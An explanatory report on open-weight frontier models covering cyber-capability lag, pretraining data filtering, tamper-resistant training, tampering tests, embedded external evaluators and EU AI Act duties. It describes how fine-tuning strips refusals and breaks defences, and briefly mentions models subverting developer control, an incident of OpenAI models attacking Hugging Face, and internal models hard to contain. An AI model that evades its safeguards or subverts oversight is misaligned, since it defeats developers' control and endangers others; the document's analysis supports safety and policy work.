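Tse and colleagues argue that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining these models takes expensive hardware and expertise. An Nvidia H200, a high-end chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights takes at least 12 of them, which few individuals could afford.

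A criminal group could easily afford to rent the hardware. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, 12 chips cost roughly $24 to $48 an hour. Using the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. The need for hardware is a more convincing barrier to retraining a large model than to using one that somebody else has already altered.

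The barrier also gets lower over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Z.ai has released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion weights, under an MIT licence. One programmer, the blogger jyn, argues in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings could run it day and night.

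### What defenders can do with the lag

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If a closed model can find a flaw today and an open-weight model will be able to find it in six months, defenders with access to the closed model have six months to fix it. The lead is useful only if the fix reaches users before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model:

time to get access + time to find and fix the flaw + time for users to install the fix < lag.

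If a software company gets access after one month and takes two months to fix the flaws in its software, and its customers take four more to update, the whole process takes seven months, which uses up the lead.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that engineers fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after Anthropic gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

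But fixing a flaw in public code like Firefox's can create a new danger, because attackers can study the fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. In these cases, the lag between proprietary and open-weight models gives defenders no protection, because an open-weight model can already build the exploits. Software companies have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

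Open-weight developers can give defenders a little more time by delaying the release of weights. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and selected security partners worked with the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking. Two weeks is long enough to warn a few partners, but most organisations would need longer to find and fix their own security flaws.

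The lag can also change, so no one can plan around it. UK AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump in closed models' hacking ability. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent in October or November. It could take longer, but a hospital that has not updated its systems by then would be relying on a delay that may not happen.

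## Which safeguards still work after weights are published?

Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners some time, but that protection ended when the weights came out. The filters that screen requests to a hosted model are separate programs, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out, and any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

Casper and colleagues review the safeguards a developer can apply before release. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist modification, test modified versions, and widen access in stages. They don't expect any safeguard to hold forever, because enough further training on enough data can undo it. The realistic aim is to make removing safeguards slow and expensive.

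### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Nobody can extract knowledge from a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents related to biological threats. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used fairly harmless facts from the same fields, such as which viruses transfer genes efficiently.

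Their filter has two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A Llama model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 biology papers. Software then searched every training document for those terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% passed at this stage, at almost no cost.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and separated the unwanted material from ordinary biology.

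Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The share would probably be lower for a frontier model, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also depends on the size of the model. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights per token, compared with 6.9 billion for this model, so the same classifier would use about 0.18% (0.83% × 6.9/32) as much computing as training.

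In the experiment, the researchers filtered less selectively than this design allows. For the first 500 billion tokens, they deleted every document the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of the total. For the last 50 billion, which included more specialised text, they made two versions, one filtered by keywords alone and one that also used the classifier. The classifier reduced deletions from 9.36% of documents to 4.96%, which means it classified almost half of the documents the keywords caught as harmless.

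Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-choice benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and built a harder test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and scored between chance and the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test.

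Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of these checks because both overlap with what the filter removes. A vaccine researcher would presumably find the filtered model less useful.

### How long the protection lasted

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the biology text they had tried to filter out. After about 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training defences. The attack stopped there, so the models may withstand more training than this.

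This is less reassuring when the attack is measured in dollars instead of training steps. An attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text. The benchmark and its papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

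Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, was much better than filtering at preventing this, but worse at withstanding further training.

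| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on ordinary Wikipedia text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Trains it on 305 million tokens of biology papers | Largely holds | Fails much sooner |
| Puts the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Trains it on the papers and puts the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Using both defences together protected better, except against the combined attack in the last row. Adding false biology to the training data gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

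How much the failure with prompts matters depends on what the model adds to a web search. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model contributes little if an attacker can find the right paper. But Casper and colleagues point out that experts search their own fields better than novices do, so a model that knows biology may find and combine papers that a filtered model would miss. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

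There are other reasons for caution. The filter's keyword list came from the same papers the researchers later used for the attack, so the filter suited the test unusually well. The models were also small and had no training as assistants. K2's pretraining took at least 130 times as much computing. The study also shares lead authors with the paper by Casper and colleagues that treats it as one of filtering's main successes. O'Brien and colleagues have published the models, which other teams can now attack.

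### Why filtering worked less well for gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found a version of filtering training data ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. It is hard to say why, because developers often don't report how much text they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. Larger models may learn more from the few relevant documents that get past a filter.

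The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In OpenAI's worst-case study, the altered biology model could use a web browser to look up information it lacked. Filtering failed in a similar situation in *Deep Ignorance*.

How well filtering works also depends on the kind of ability a developer wants to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in only a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus mutates. It has worked poorly against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, because neither requires special knowledge. In some studies, filtering out harmful text made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because they had been trained on too little of it to recognise it.

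Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. Repairing a flaw requires understanding how it works, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary programming. A developer could delete hacking manuals from the training data, but could hardly delete code, documentation and bug reports without ruining the model for its main customers.

A filter on pretraining data also cannot catch what a model is trained on afterwards. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. The model's score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The card calls this ability "emergent", which is a little misleading, since Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks. Z.ai could have left out those tasks, though further training on general programming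 might still have improved the model's hacking.

### Training a model to resist changes

If a model has already learned something dangerous, the developer can try to make that knowledge unusable with "unlearning" methods. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep it unusable when someone trains the model further.

Circuit breaking works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads. Let h(x) be the activations for a text x before the training and h′(x) those afterwards. In a simplified form, the training minimises

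L = Σ |h′(x) − h(x)|² + λ Σ max(0, cos(h′(x), h(x))).

The first sum is over harmless texts and is smallest when the activations don't change. The second is over harmful texts and reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, so that later layers can no longer process them in the usual way. λ sets the balance between the two sums.

Other methods include the attacker in the training. The developer simulates an attack that changes the weights θ by some amount Δ, then minimises

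L_benign(θ) − λ L_harmful(θ + Δ),

where each L is the model's error on one kind of task. Because of the minus sign, training favours weights that are still bad at harmful tasks after the attack. The obvious difficulty is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that in other researchers' tests, the best withstood only several hundred training steps, and many failed within dozens. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because each step uses a batch of examples. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. Still, outside testers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in the original papers, partly by changing details of the attack that the designers had held fixed.

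The deeper reason is probably that post-training suppresses knowledge more than it removes it. Further training can then restore an ability with very little data, even if the data is unrelated to it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which ten unrelated examples were enough to break a leading unlearning method. Defences that withstand repeated training tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge, so developers have little reason to use them. Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model during pretraining, so that the developer can withhold those parts, but have so far done this only at small scale.

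### Testing modified versions

A developer that cannot prevent modification can still test what a modified model could do. Ordinary tests measure the model with its refusals intact, so they give only a lower limit on what an attacker could get from it. In a tampering test, the developer removes the refusals, trains the model on the dangerous subject and measures it again. The difference between the two results is sometimes called the safety gap. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap grows with model size, because refusals conceal more ability in a larger model.

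The best example of testing a model by adversarial fine-tuning before release is still OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this. They also checked the documentation of ten popular language-model families from 2025. Six described at least some selection of training data for safety, though a few of these described it only for later training. A tampering test was reported only for gpt-oss, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported.

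A tampering test makes a model safer only if the developer is prepared to act on the result. The test can also miss weaknesses, because attackers can fine-tune models, merge them, compress them or edit particular weights, and the outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on the data and settings. A model may therefore pass only because the testers chose a weak attack. There is no standard set of attacks, so a developer can also pick ones that its model will survive.

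### Releasing in stages

Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, delays the irreversible step of publishing the weights while the developer learns more. The developer can offer the model to a few partners, then through an API, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. But people with bad intentions can wait for the weights, so an uneventful trial with trusted partners is weak evidence of what will happen after publication.

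A developer could also let users run most of a model on their own machines while keeping some layers on its servers. Generating each token then requires sending data between the two, which is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that nobody knows how hard this would be for a frontier model. Another option is encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights, but in practice this works only for models with tens of millions of weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than K3 has. Neither arrangement is open-weight release, since users can't run the whole model independently.

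### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai proposed a way to combine these measures. Tse and colleagues judge the risk of a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own.
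- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible, including after modification by a well-resourced attacker.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same model could therefore be unacceptable before hospitals repair their systems and acceptable afterward. This test works better for a product sold in one country than for weights posted online, which reach every country at once, including the least prepared.

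Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because publishing the weights ends the developer's control over users and makes the model available to every kind of attacker. If a developer stops nine in ten attempts to misuse a closed model, publishing its weights would allow ten times as many attempts to go ahead, all else being equal.

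Before training, a developer following the framework would filter its data and estimate the likely safety gap. Before release, it would simulate tampering, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with tools people already have. It would repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the model or its release plan. It would then place the model in one of three zones. A green model can be released with ordinary precautions, a yellow one needs restricted or staged access, and a red one stays unreleased.

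The yellow zone, where a model's risk is tolerable only while access is restricted, is the hardest to apply. Publishing the model's weights later requires some change beyond the passage of time. For instance, defenders might have fixed the flaws the model can find, or closer study might have shown that it is less dangerous than the developer feared.

Z.ai has a commercial interest in where the thresholds are set. The framework relies on an overall judgement rather than numerical limits for open-weight models, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. But Z.ai also endorsed stricter thresholds for its own kind of product and acknowledged that a few harmful examples can undo safety training. If it had wanted only to deflect criticism, it would probably have asked for something milder.

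### Z.ai's own releases

Z.ai's record before the framework is mixed. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any of these safeguards in the documentation for GLM-4.5, its 2025 model. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which Tse and colleagues present as an example of staged release. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese lab had previously made a public decision to delay weights on safety grounds.

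The same article lists the protections Z.ai added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is in the weights. Axios reported that when Z.ai announced the model, it conceded that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after release.

Tse and colleagues call testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release, but the GLM-5.3 model card includes no such tests. Z.ai may have run some without putting them on the card. The card lists sixteen benchmark results, three of them on hacking, and has nothing about refusals or filtered data. By the time it was archived, people had downloaded the model about 410,000 times in a month and shared 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

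GLM-5.3 came out three months before the framework, so GLM-5.4 is a fairer test. On 23 November, Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, opened the model to all subscribers of its coding service. According to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), the API was to follow once Z.ai had completed a safety assessment, and the company planned to release the weights "responsibly". Subscribers therefore had the model before the assessment was finished and, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), before Z.ai had published a full technical description.

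This is a looser sequence than the one for GLM-5.3, when security partners got access first, though Z.ai could still withdraw a hosted model if it found a problem. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported that the API opened on 2 December, so if Z.ai kept to its plan, it completed the assessment within nine days of the subscriber launch. Z.ai has said that its next model will be considerably larger. If the safety gap does grow with size, a published tampering test would be more useful for that model than for any Z.ai has released so far.

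## Who can oversee an open model, and who can oversee a closed one?

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 includes no tampering test, but anyone with the hardware can download the model and run one, which outsiders can't do with Claude or GPT-6. But the weights don't show who is using GLM-5.3 to break into networks, or whether Z.ai ran its own tampering test and what it found.

Overseeing AI can mean examining a model, watching how people use it, or checking how its developer behaves. Open weights help outsiders examine a model, while hosting a model helps its developer watch how people use it. Neither helps much with checking the developer's conduct, because outsiders need to see the company's records and question its staff, and a company can refuse both whether its models are open or closed.

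### Research that needs the weights

A researcher with the weights can read a model's activations, change them and observe the effects, which an API does not normally allow. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open-weight model with the same tools a real attacker would use. Other people can repeat the experiment on the same model, whereas a developer may change or withdraw a hosted one. Solaiman, now chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

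Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a release that let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. In one study they mention, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, trained a second network in 2025 to sort R1's activations into features with recognisable meanings, such as one that became active when R1 was about to backtrack. Strengthening a feature changed R1's reasoning, but only if the researchers waited until R1 had written its usual opening words. When they strengthened a feature too much, R1 tended to return to its normal behaviour before becoming incoherent.

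This was an early result from one company. It matters because some proposed safeguards also work by adjusting activations, and a method designed for ordinary chat models might fail on a reasoning model. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the same experiment on o1 without the company's help.

### What the weights leave out

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. Outsiders also can't see what the developer rewarded, which problems appeared in earlier checkpoints, or what the model did inside the company before release.

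The four questions below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors. Apollo, which specialises in detecting models that scheme against their developers, will try to answer the questions at OpenAI. The other two columns are an inference about how far an outsider could answer them for an open-weight model.

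| Question | Can weights alone answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did training encourage subversion? | Mostly not | Rewards, training data and checkpoints |
| Can tests provoke subversion? | Yes, as far as any test can | The developer's own test results |
| Has the model attempted it inside the company? | No | Logs of internal use |
| Would the model's reasoning reveal it? | Partly | The company's monitoring system |

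Olmo 3's data and checkpoints are public, so outsiders could make real progress on the first question, but they would still need Ai2's logs for the third.

### Who can see how people use a model?

A developer that hosts a model can search its traffic for abuse, as Anthropic did when it investigated distillation. Outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to publish. Many customers build the model into their own products, and the developer may know little about the people who use those products. Tse and colleagues concede that closed developers' view of downstream use is "narrow", though it is still much better than an open-weight developer's.

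Hosts can also label a model's output, which helps people recognise AI-generated text and images. Anyone who runs the weights privately can avoid this labelling, just as they can avoid monitoring.

### Checking a developer's conduct

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what this involves. METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of later evidence, including its own tests. Publishing Opus 4.6's weights would not have revealed the counting mistake.

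METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with much more internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but only someone who read both versions could see how close Anthropic's estimate was to 2.

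### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour that led OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who test only the finished model also can't check a company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo therefore favours embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access to its internal systems.

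Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they oversee.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, each with its own project. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens Goodfire's arrangement to contract work. The terms for Apollo and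 for Transluce, a non-profit research lab, compare with METR's terms at Anthropic as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Access similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | The four questions about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models |
| Publication | METR's findings, with no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
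| Redactions | Predefined categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Anthropic's arrangement is broader than OpenAI's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's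 internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

But OpenAI's terms have some strengths. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

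### What reaches the public

Giving an evaluator more access does not necessarily give everyone else more evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, whereas its October announcement allowed redactions only in predefined categories. METR had started the work in August, before the announcement.

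METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised the team. Without the missing evidence, readers can't judge which end of this wide range is more likely.

A British parliamentary committee has tried to get the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the details could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11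 December. Anthropic's reason for refusing is much weaker against that request, since a confidential copy would help competitors only if it leaked.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She says companies could then copy each other's safety methods, scientists with different incentives could join the debate, and readers could tell good evaluators from friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR published its methods for that investigation but not its prompts or code. Her third reason is especially relevant here because Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and set the terms, whatever powers governments may also have.

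Open weights avoid part of this problem. If one team reports that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, another can run the same test and disagree.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

Public testing covers only released models. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the companies had struggled to contain or control these internal models in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. These accounts come from inside the companies, and outsiders can't check them by testing released models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

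Keeping such a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's own staff may already be using it to write code and build its successor. Embedded evaluators can examine this internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. But evaluators are not always allowed to discuss the models they study. Transluce will study at least one internal-only OpenAI model and cannot publish the results. Brinsa reports that METR's work on Anthropic's acceleration relied on records and interviews, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

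An open-weight developer can have the same blind spot. Downloading GLM-5.3 told nobody how Z.ai was using GLM-5.4 before its launch.

### When more companies train their own models

If many products use the same base model, a single flaw in it can affect all of them. Tse and colleagues warn of "correlated and cascading failures" but do not measure how often these happen. For example, suppose there are five products, and any given base model has a 10% chance of a particular serious flaw that later training doesn't remove.

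| | One shared base | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five products have the flaw | 10% | 0.1⁵, or 0.001% |
| Chance that at least one has it | 10% | 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41% |
| Average number of flawed products | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Separate models make a simultaneous failure much less likely, but they don't make the average product safer. Investigators also have to examine five models to find what one investigation of a shared base might have found. If developers training their first model are less careful and the chance of a flaw rises to 20%, the average number of flawed products doubles to one.

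The calculation assumes that the five models fail independently, which is too optimistic because developers train on the same web pages and sometimes on the outputs of the same models. In the subliminal-learning experiments, hidden traits mostly failed to pass between models with different bases, which is some evidence that separate weights help. But those experiments covered one kind of flaw, and a mistake in widely copied data could still reach all five models. The claim that in-house training reduces common failures in practice is therefore an inference.

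Every new model also needs its own evaluation, whether it is trained from scratch or derived from another model. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. Cursor had to test Composer 2 regardless of what others knew about Kimi K2.5. But a company that builds on Kimi K3 can start from the weaknesses that UK AISI, CAISI and other outsiders have already found, while a company that trains from scratch has to find its model's weaknesses itself.

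A company pretraining its first frontier model will probably have a less experienced safety team, but this is a guess. A new developer can hire experienced people or, like Cursor, work with a company that has trained models before. Experienced developers also make mistakes, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed.

When Cursor moved to Grok 4.5, outsiders lost only a partial view of its product, because they had been able to examine K2.5 but never Composer 2 itself.

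Embedded evaluators could give some outsiders a better view, if there are enough evaluators. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo needs six people for four months to study four questions at one company. Doing the same at five new developers would take thirty people, and each developer would have to agree to let them in.

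## What do AI laws require of open, derived and in-house models?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give evaluators access to their models. A law can impose duties on developers that would rather refuse, but it has to define who counts as the developer. That is simple when one company trains a model and sells access to it, but harder when Moonshot trains Kimi K2.5, Cursor retrains it, and other people remove the refusals from other copies. European and American lawmakers mostly decide by how much computing went into the model, though they use different methods to count it.

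### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, whether free or paid. Under the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Kimi K2's pretraining took about 30 times that threshold.

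Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from only the first two duties. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and basic information about the architecture and use. The Act does not require the training data or code, so what it counts as open source is much closer to a permissively licensed open-weight model than to the Open Source Initiative's definition.

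According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a qualifying licence must allow use, modification and distribution without commercial restrictions, and charging business users under a second licence counts as monetisation. Olmo 3's Apache licence should qualify. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly doesn't, because large hosts must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. K2.5 is less clear, because its licence only requires big businesses to display the model's name, which is similar to the attribution many open licences require.

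The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Operations used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data count towards the total. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

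Some open-weight models are probably over this line. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so its pretraining would reach the threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens.

Alibaba used 36 trillion training tokens for the much smaller Qwen3 8B, so Meta could easily have used more than 40 trillion. In that case, publishing the weights would not exempt Meta from any of the Act's duties.

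The training summary requirement applies to every kind of provider. Under the Commission's template, providers list their main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, any models on the market that generated synthetic training data, and the model they started from. They don't have to list individual works, so an author usually can't use the summary to find out whether a particular book was included. The summary does cover much of the information about a model's ancestry that Chae and colleagues wanted on a safety card, including for closed models.

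The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so it can now check these summaries properly. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Cursor, with reported revenue of about $2 billion, 3% would be about $60 million.

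### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when

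added training compute > ⅓ × original training compute.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a presumption within a case-by-case judgement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes it sound more like a fixed rule, under which those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

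Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* discusses the guidelines' fallback for modifiers that can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, which developers often keep private. The threshold for becoming a provider is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, including any new training data.

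Composer 2 is well past the threshold if Cursor's figures are right. By Robinson's account, Cursor added three times the base model's compute, which is nine times the amount that triggers the presumption. Cursor's share of the total compute is therefore about 75%, while the threshold is 25%. The fallback gives the same result, because the earlier minimum estimate of Cursor's contribution, 9 × 10²⁴ operations, exceeds both fixed thresholds.

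By the same estimate, training the whole model took at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Cursor may therefore have taken a base model from below the systemic-risk threshold to above it, which would bring the heavier duties. Cursor would also have had to name K2.5 in its training summary, even if Moonshot's licence allowed it to leave the name out of the product.

The estimate of the total is uncertain because it depends on Robinson's imprecise figure. If K2.5 took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as Cursor's later chart implies, Composer 2 passes 10²⁵ only if Cursor added at least two-thirds as much again. That leaves a fairly wide margin for error. Cursor could also argue that a model built for coding isn't general-purpose, though a model that reads instructions, plans work and writes prose about it would be hard to call narrow. The Commission, and ultimately the EU's courts, would have to decide.

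### What the one-third rule misses

For K2.5, the threshold of a third of the original compute is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $1.1 million at the speed and price assumed earlier for Grok 4.5. The Commission calls the threshold high, but many companies could spend that much without thinking of themselves as model developers. Because the threshold is a fraction of the original compute, a company can add far more training to a large base model than to a small one before it becomes a provider.

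At the other extreme, removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing. If someone trains K2.5 on a thousand examples of a thousand tokens each, the added compute is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations,

about a ten-millionth of the threshold. The Commission could still find that this changed the model's systemic risk significantly, since compute is only an indicator. It would then have to find the person who did it.

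Successive changes can also avoid triggering the presumption. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original model's training compute, none of them triggers it, even though the final model has had 1.9 times the original training compute.

### California and New York

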